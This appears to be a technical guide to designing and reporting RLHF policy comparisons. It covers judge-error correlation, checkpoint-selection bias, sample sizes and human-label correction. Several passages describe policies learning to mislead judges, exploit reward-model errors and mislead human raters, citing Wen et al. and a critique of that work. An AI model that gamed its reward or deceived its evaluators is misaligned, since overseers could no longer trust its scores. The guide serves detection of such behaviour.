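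Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the panel's average is accurate. If the judges' errors all have the same variance σ², part of that variance remains in the average and the rest appears as disagreement. In a panel of four with an effective number of 1.5, two thirds remains in the average and one third appears as disagreement. As the judges' errors become more alike, disagreement falls and the error in the average grows.

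Detecting an error that all the judges share requires an anchor, an outside measure of quality such as an answer key or a separate evaluator. If the only anchor is noisy, its noise looks like a shared error, because every judge seems to underrate a response that the anchor overrates. If the anchor's error η is uncorrelated with the judges' average error ē, the difference between the judges' average score and the anchor's score has variance var(ē) + var(η).

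This problem affects the estimate of 1.5 effective judges, because Afrin and Shihab used another reward model as the anchor. If the anchor's error variance was half that of each judge, the true correlation between the judges' errors would be 0.33 instead of 0.56, and the panel would be worth two judges. If the anchor's error variance was 1.25 times that of each judge, four independent judges would have produced the same measurement. An anchor that shared the judges' errors would hide part of their correlation and bias the estimate the other way. Kohli's estimate is less exposed to anchor noise because its anchor is the majority judgment of 100 people.

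Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two anchors. They subtract each anchor's score from the panel's, which leaves the differences in error, ē − η₁ and ē − η₂, and calculate the covariance of these differences across many responses. If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, this covariance equals var(ē), the variance of the panel's own error. In simulated data with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate at the highest noise level was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an answer key and a held-out judge.

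The correction has so far worked only in simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two real anchors, reward models from the Llama and Mistral families, and found that their scores correlated at 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two anchors that both track quality and have unrelated errors should correlate positively. The negative correlation suggests that at least one anchor measures open-ended quality badly or that their errors are related, and either problem would make the correction unreliable.

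They also derived a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on how far the panel can overrate the best-scoring of K responses. They tried it on GSM8K with 80 pairs of responses and the answer key as one of the anchors. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 settings, the limit was no lower than the largest error possible on the scale, so it provided no information. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a useful limit would need roughly 100,000 pairs. Even then, the certificate would cover a policy whose responses keep changing during training only if the assumptions about errors continued to hold.

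### Checks on the policy's own responses

Since another judge's score may contain the same error, a team needs some evidence that doesn't come from a judge. The easiest way to get it is to read the responses, which exposed a problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment that neither the gold judge nor GPT-4.1 detected. If a policy misleads the judge in 5 percent of its responses, a random sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one example. The team should also read some of the highest-scoring responses before looking at the judge's explanations, which may be persuasive. Reading is much less likely to catch subtle factual errors.

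A set of prompts with known answers can catch errors that look convincing. In Rentschler and Roberts's runs, checking against the answer key revealed a collapse that the reward didn't show. A team can have the held-out judge grade responses to these prompts without the key, then calculate the share of wrong answers it accepts at each checkpoint. If that share rises from 20 to 50 percent, the judge has become less reliable on this policy's responses, even if the policy's accuracy hasn't changed. A small rise is less worrying, because a better policy may solve the easy problems and leave only mistakes that are hard to spot.

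The answers in this set need to stay out of training. Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10 percent of training prompts kept accuracy stable, and that even 1 percent prevented most of the collapse. A team that trains this way needs other prompts for the final test. Success on exact-answer prompts also doesn't establish that the judge is reliable on other tasks, since a policy may answer arithmetic questions correctly and still mislead the judge on creative writing.

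Human comparisons are most useful late in training. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the gold score began rising rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a human check at step 500 might have found nothing unusual. People can compare responses from an early checkpoint with responses from the final one, without knowing which is which. If the judge strongly prefers the final checkpoint and people don't, the judge has probably been fooled. A sample of 100 comparisons is enough to detect a large discrepancy, such as a win rate of 90 percent with the judge and 50 percent with people, because the margin of error is about 10 points.

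Human raters may be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that raters with 3 to 10 minutes per item accepted a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this result, and found no supporting evidence when they corrected and reran one of the experiments. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Whatever the size of the effect, raters need enough time to check the claims in a response, and access to sources where the task requires it.

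A sudden jump in the evaluator's score is another reason to look closely, and so is a score that seems too high for the model's size, such as an 8-billion-parameter policy outscoring Gemini 2.5 on creative writing. But a jump can also be genuine, like the early rise from 30 to more than 90 percent in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, which was a real gain in accuracy according to the answer key. The team should therefore save checkpoints from before and after any jump and compare their responses to the same prompts. A policy that gradually learns to mislead the judge will produce no jump, so the team should read samples even when the curve is smooth.

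## Designing, running and reporting a policy comparison

A team can't undo tuning its settings on the test prompts or using its only outside judge to pick a checkpoint, so it needs to make most of the decisions in a policy comparison before training. A sensible order is to fix the question and the smallest difference worth acting on, reserve prompts and evaluators, assign one evaluator to choosing checkpoints and another to reporting, match the policies' training budgets, train several seeds, and score every policy with every evaluator.

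### The question and the number of prompts

The team's question determines what it has to repeat. If it will release one of two finished policies, it only needs to compare those two. If it wants to know which reward model or training method generally produces better policies, it has to train several policies with each one, because single runs can differ by chance.

The smallest difference that matters determines the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs

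n = 7.85 · V / δ²

prompts, where V is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two policies' scores. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 969 prompts. When a judge picks a winner on each prompt, V is about 0.25, so detecting a true win rate of 55 percent takes about 785 prompts and detecting one of 53 percent takes about 2,180.

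With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is √(0.5 · 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 3.1 points either way, so a measured win rate of 52 percent is compatible with no difference.

Sometimes each policy competes against a common baseline instead of against the other policy. If the two policies answer separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 2.2 points. If they answer the same 1,000 prompts and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

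Related prompts provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that treated the questions as independent. For the same reason, a prompt whose two responses are judged in both orders still counts as one prompt. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the variance, but only up to a limit. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two thirds.

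Very small tests are unreliable even for a rough ranking. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran evaluations of nine models with new random seeds, and scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7 percent on about 36 questions and 55.6 percent on a later test of 500.

### Reserving prompts and evaluators

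The team needs three sets of prompts: one for training, one for choosing checkpoints and settings, and one for the final comparison. Nobody should score a policy on the final set until the team has made all its choices. Variants of the same question belong in the same set.

Evaluators should be divided in a similar way. The training reward model supplies the reward, another evaluator helps choose checkpoints, and a third supplies the main result. The third should have as few entries as possible in the provenance table. The team should also fix the judge's prompt and the way the policies generate responses. Verma reports a trained model that beat its baseline by 16.7 points when it always chose the most likely next word, but lost by 23.6 points with thinking mode on.

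Analysis plans change, so the team should log the changes. In their rent-seeking experiments, Wang and colleagues froze the analysis plan before each experiment and recorded every later change, along with the data they had seen by then. When they rewrote the judge's prompt, they discarded all the judge's earlier judgements. They labelled analyses added after seeing data as exploratory.

### Choosing a checkpoint

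Choosing the best checkpoint by a noisy score and then reporting that same score overstates the checkpoint's quality. For example, if 20 equally good checkpoints are scored independently, each with a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest score will be on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true value. Scores on the same prompts tend to be correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the bias to about 2.1 points.

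Much of this bias cancels if both methods have the same number of checkpoints. If one method has 20 and the other has 5, and the scores are independent, the first gains an extra 1.1 points from luck.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the bias in 75 training runs. For each run, they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points more accurate on the questions used to pick it, but only 0.05 points more accurate on the other half.

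Choosing a checkpoint probably matters more in RLHF, because a policy can get much worse late in training, as in Yang and colleagues' science runs. Chang and colleagues advise settling on a checkpoint before the independent test and reporting the final checkpoint too. Their advice applies equally well to RLHF.

Chance variation in scores also exaggerates the fall from the peak. Wang and colleagues simulated runs in which quality never declined. The highest score was still 0.09 standard deviations above the final one on average, and smoothing the curve first reduced the gap to 0.02.

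New prompts remove the luck but not the judge's consistent errors, so the team also needs a different evaluator for the final result.

### What Holdout Best-of-N proves

A team may want to reuse scores it already has instead of collecting new ones. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) worked out when this can give an unbiased result. They consider a judge whose scores vary between calls. Each candidate response has K scores, and a selection rule picks the candidate with the highest average over J scores. The goal is to estimate the judge's expected score for the candidate the rule picks.

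They prove that an exactly unbiased estimate from the existing scores is possible if J is smaller than K, so that the rule leaves at least one score per candidate unused, and impossible otherwise. The impossibility proof starts with a judge that answers yes or no. The expected value of anything calculated from K such answers per candidate is a polynomial of degree at most K in that candidate's chance of a yes. The quantity to estimate is a polynomial of degree J + 1, so the two cannot match when J is K or more.

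The Holdout estimator chooses a winner using K − 1 of each candidate's K scores and evaluates it with the remaining one, so it never uses the same score to choose a winner and to evaluate that winner. With three scores per candidate, it picks a winner using scores 1 and 2 and records that winner's score 3. It then repeats this with scores 2 and 3, recording score 1, and with scores 3 and 1, recording score 2, and averages the three recorded scores.

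Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. With independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every score, the best unbiased estimator has a worst-case squared error that shrinks like σ²/√K, while an estimator that allows some bias can achieve σ²/K. Halving the typical error in the worst case therefore takes about 16 times as many scores with the unbiased estimator, compared with four times as many with the biased one.

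For two equally good candidates with 16 scores each, Shah and Li's formulas give Holdout a typical error of 0.34σ. Reporting the higher of the two averages has a typical error of 0.25σ, even though it overstates the result by 0.14σ on average. But in one simulation that chose among random sets of four from eight equally good candidates, Holdout had the smaller squared error, at 0.045 compared with 0.080 for the biased method.

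The error is smaller if the rule uses a fixed number of scores to choose a policy and leaves the rest for evaluation. The squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K when scores are bounded. If a team can pay for new scores, an even simpler option is to get one for the winner, which removes the bias even if every existing score was used to choose it.

The theorem is about responses, but a team could apply the idea to checkpoints by splitting its prompts into K blocks and treating each block's average as one score. Different rotations may pick different checkpoints, so the result describes the selection procedure, not any single checkpoint. To evaluate the checkpoint it will release, the team should score it on new prompts.

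Holdout also assumes the scores are independent. In a simulation where each candidate's scores correlated at 0.4 and had a standard deviation of 0.4, it overstated the result by 0.135. It doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently wrong, because it estimates that judge's average score. Shah and Li tested it only on simulated scores.

### Matching budgets and repeating runs

Where a team stops training can change how two policies compare. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with a Qwen reward model and a Llama policy with a Llama reward model. At a KL divergence of 4, the two policies had nearly the same capture index (the unearned share of the training gain), 0.14 for Qwen and 0.17 for Llama. By 600 steps, the indices had risen to 0.41 for Qwen and 0.66 for Llama. The study's Llama policies had by then reached KL divergences of 179 and 261, compared with 112 and 119 for its Qwen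 policies.

Comparing policies at equal KL shows how much each gained for the same amount of change, while comparing them at equal steps shows the gain from the same amount of training. The safest choice is to plot every evaluator's score against both KL and steps. Tuning is also part of the budget, so each method should get the same number of attempts to find good settings.

To compare methods and not just two finished policies, a team also needs repeated runs. The sample-size formula for seeds resembles the one for prompts:

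seeds per method = 7.85 · 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores between repeated runs and Δ is the difference to detect. In Verma's experiments, which were small and used checkable rewards, σ was about 5 points. With that σ, it takes 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point difference, 44 to detect a 3-point difference, and 99 to detect a 2-point difference.

Few teams can afford 99 runs of RLHF, but many need far fewer because their results vary less. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models and at most about 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents ran the training, found standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four seeds per method are roughly enough to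 detect a 2-point difference.

The formula is optimistic for so few runs, because the team has to estimate σ from the same runs. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two starting models for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. Average accuracy was 69.58 percent for one (standard deviation 0.19 points) and 67.47 percent for the other (1.08 points), and the first scored higher with every seed. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero only if we assume that results vary equally between runs for both models.

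Changing only the seed may also miss the main source of variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three draws of training data with eight seeds, and the seed explained at most 10 percent of the variance. In RLHF, a full repeat would also resample the preference data and retrain the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest that a result obtained with one reward model may not hold with another.

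More prompts cannot make up for too few runs. Suppose σ is 1.5 points, each method has three seeds, and the sampling of prompts adds a standard error of 1.6 points to the difference. The total standard error is

√(2 · 1.5² / 3 + 1.6²) ≈ 2.0 points

Even with unlimited prompts, it would still be 1.2 points.

### Scoring every policy with every evaluator

In a crossed design, two reward models each train a policy, and each scores both policies. An evaluator unrelated to either reward model also scores both. The numbers below are invented and show gains over the same starting policy, in standard deviations on a common scale.

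| Evaluator | Policy A | Policy B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A (trained policy A) | 1.9 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Reward model B (trained policy B) | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Third evaluator | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Each reward model ranks its own policy first. The own-evaluator premium is the average gain under a policy's own reward model minus the average gain under the other reward model:

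(1.9 + 1.8)/2 − (1.3 + 1.2)/2 = 0.6

Averaging over both policies and both reward models is important because it removes any real advantage of one policy, along with any tendency of either reward model to give high scores overall. Reward model A favors policy A by 0.7, which includes any real advantage of that policy. The same advantage reduces the amount by which reward model B favors policy B, which is 0.5, so it cancels when the two figures are averaged.

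Some of the premium may be real improvement. Reward model A might reward thorough answers while reward model B rewards concise ones, and readers might want both. Each policy would then improve in a way that the other reward model gives little weight to, and calling the whole 0.6 an error would understate what both policies learned.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example of a preference for length that was mostly justified. People tended to give higher scores to the longer summaries in a machine-written set. Correcting a judge for length lowered its success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43, though the test covered only 20 articles.

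To find out what makes up the premium, a team can remove one feature from the responses and score them again. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that strip out formatting, lists of resources and other habits and leave the rest of the text unchanged. For a Qwen policy trained with a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the growth in unearned reward. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4 percent and resource lists for about 5 percent. If stripping the formatting removes half of the premium, the team can ask people whether they find the formatting useful. The method is limited, because all the rules together explained only 6 to 30 percent of the growth.

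Policies can exploit many errors even when the premium is small. If both reward models overrate confident answers, each will overrate them in the other's policy too, and the premium won't include that error. The third evaluator can help detect some of these shared errors. In the example, policy A gains less under the third evaluator than under either reward model, which could reflect errors the two reward models share or a difference in the third evaluator's criteria.

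The invented results support the claim that both policies improved, provided the third evaluator is trustworthy, but they don't show which policy is better. Policy A scores 0.1 higher on the average of the two reward models, while policy B scores 0.1 higher on the third evaluator. If the difference on the third evaluator has a standard error of 0.1, including variation between seeds, its interval runs from about 0.3 in favour of B to 0.1 in favour of A. A team that had set 0.4 as the smallest difference worth acting on could conclude that, by this evaluator's standard, the policies are close enough to choose the cheaper one.

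### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

People can usually rate only a small share of the responses, while a judge can score them all. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine the two, which uses the human-rated sample to estimate the judge's average error and correct for it. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the judge works.

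Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the method to comparisons of two systems. For each prompt, take policy A's score minus policy B's. Let H be the average human difference on the labelled prompts, J₁ the judge's average difference on the same prompts, and J₂ its average difference on the remaining prompts. The corrected estimate is

λ · J₂ + (H − λ · J₁)

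The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) sets λ from the data. With L labelled and U unlabelled prompts, the best value is Cov(H, J) / [(1 + L/U) Var(J)], where H and J are the human and judge differences.

Here is an invented example. A team has 2,000 prompts, and people rate both policies' responses to a random 200 of them. People favour policy A by 0.30 points on average, and the judge favours it by 0.50 on the same prompts and 0.60 on the other 1,800. Human and judge differences both have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.6, so λ is 0.54. The estimate is

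0.54 · 0.60 + (0.30 − 0.54 · 0.50) = 0.35

| Method | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 200 human labels alone | 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| Combined | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.58 |

The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it reflects only sampling error, not the judge's bias. The combined interval is about as wide as one from 296 human labels alone.

When there are many more unlabelled prompts than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and judge differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36 percent. At 0.27, the within-prompt correlation that Landesberg found for GPT-5, the saving would be only about 7 percent.

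Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six machine translation datasets. Nominal 95 percent intervals from one LLM-based metric alone contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than intervals from human labels alone. The standard test can produce too many false positives when the labelled sample is small, so Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative.

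The correction works even when the judge is closely related to the training signal. A team could use the training reward model itself, but if a policy has exploited that model's errors, the model's scores will probably correlate less with human ratings, and using it will save few labels. The labelled prompts must be a random sample of the test prompts, and people must rate responses from the policies being compared. Errors in the human ratings carry over into the corrected estimate, so if people overlook false claims, the estimate won't account for them.

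When a judge gives verdicts such as "correct" or "incorrect", *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled set to estimate how often the judge passes good and bad answers. If the judge passes 90 percent of good answers, 30 percent of bad ones and 60 percent overall, the true share of good answers is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50 percent. A team should estimate these rates separately for each policy, because training can raise the share of bad answers that the judge accepts.

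### Reading the pattern of results

If all evaluators favour the same policy by similar amounts, that policy is probably better, especially if the evaluators have few known links to each other or to training. They may still share an error, however. If they agree on the ranking but the gain is much larger under the training reward model than under the others, the ranking may be correct and the size of the gain exaggerated.

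If only the training reward model or a related evaluator shows a gain, the most likely explanation is that the policy exploited errors they share. But the outside evaluator may be too noisy to detect a real gain. For example, win rates of 54 percent under the training reward model and 52 percent under an outside judge, each with a margin of error of 3 points, don't show that the two disagree, even though only the first interval excludes 50 percent. To test for disagreement, the team should subtract one evaluator's result from the other's on each prompt and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. If the team also tracks both scores during training, as Yang and colleagues did with their two judges, curves that move in opposite directions are stronger evidence of disagreement.

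When outside evaluators disagree, a majority vote can mislead, because two evaluators that share an error would outvote one that doesn't. It is more useful to find the prompts on which they disagree and check whether the disagreements depend on length, topic or a particular habit. People can then rate the responses to a random sample of those prompts. If the raters are divided too, the reasonable conclusion is that the better policy depends on what its users want.

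### What to disclose and what to ask

A report on a policy comparison should give readers:

- the base model, training data and source of labels for every policy, reward model and evaluator
- the judge's prompt, rubric and version, and the settings used to generate responses
- how many checkpoints and settings the team tried for each method, and which evaluator and prompts it used to choose among them
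- every policy's score under every evaluator, including the training reward model and the starting policy, with the method used to put scores on a common scale
- scores, KL divergence and response length throughout training
- the number of prompts and seeds, and whether the intervals cover variation between runs
- how the team sampled responses for human rating, and how often raters agreed with each other
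- changes to the plan, and a random sample of responses from the final policies.

Someone reading another team's results rarely gets all of this. The links between evaluator and reward model matter most when the policies trained on different reward models. When both trained on the same one for a similar time, noise and unequal tuning are often the bigger concerns. These questions cover most cases:

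- What does the evaluator share with the model that gave the reward?
- Did the same scores choose the checkpoint and report its quality?
- Did both methods get the same training and the same number of attempts at tuning?
- Would the difference survive another run with a new seed and a new reward model?
- Does the ranking hold under an evaluator unrelated to either policy's training?
- Did anyone read the responses, check them against known answers or ask people to compare them?
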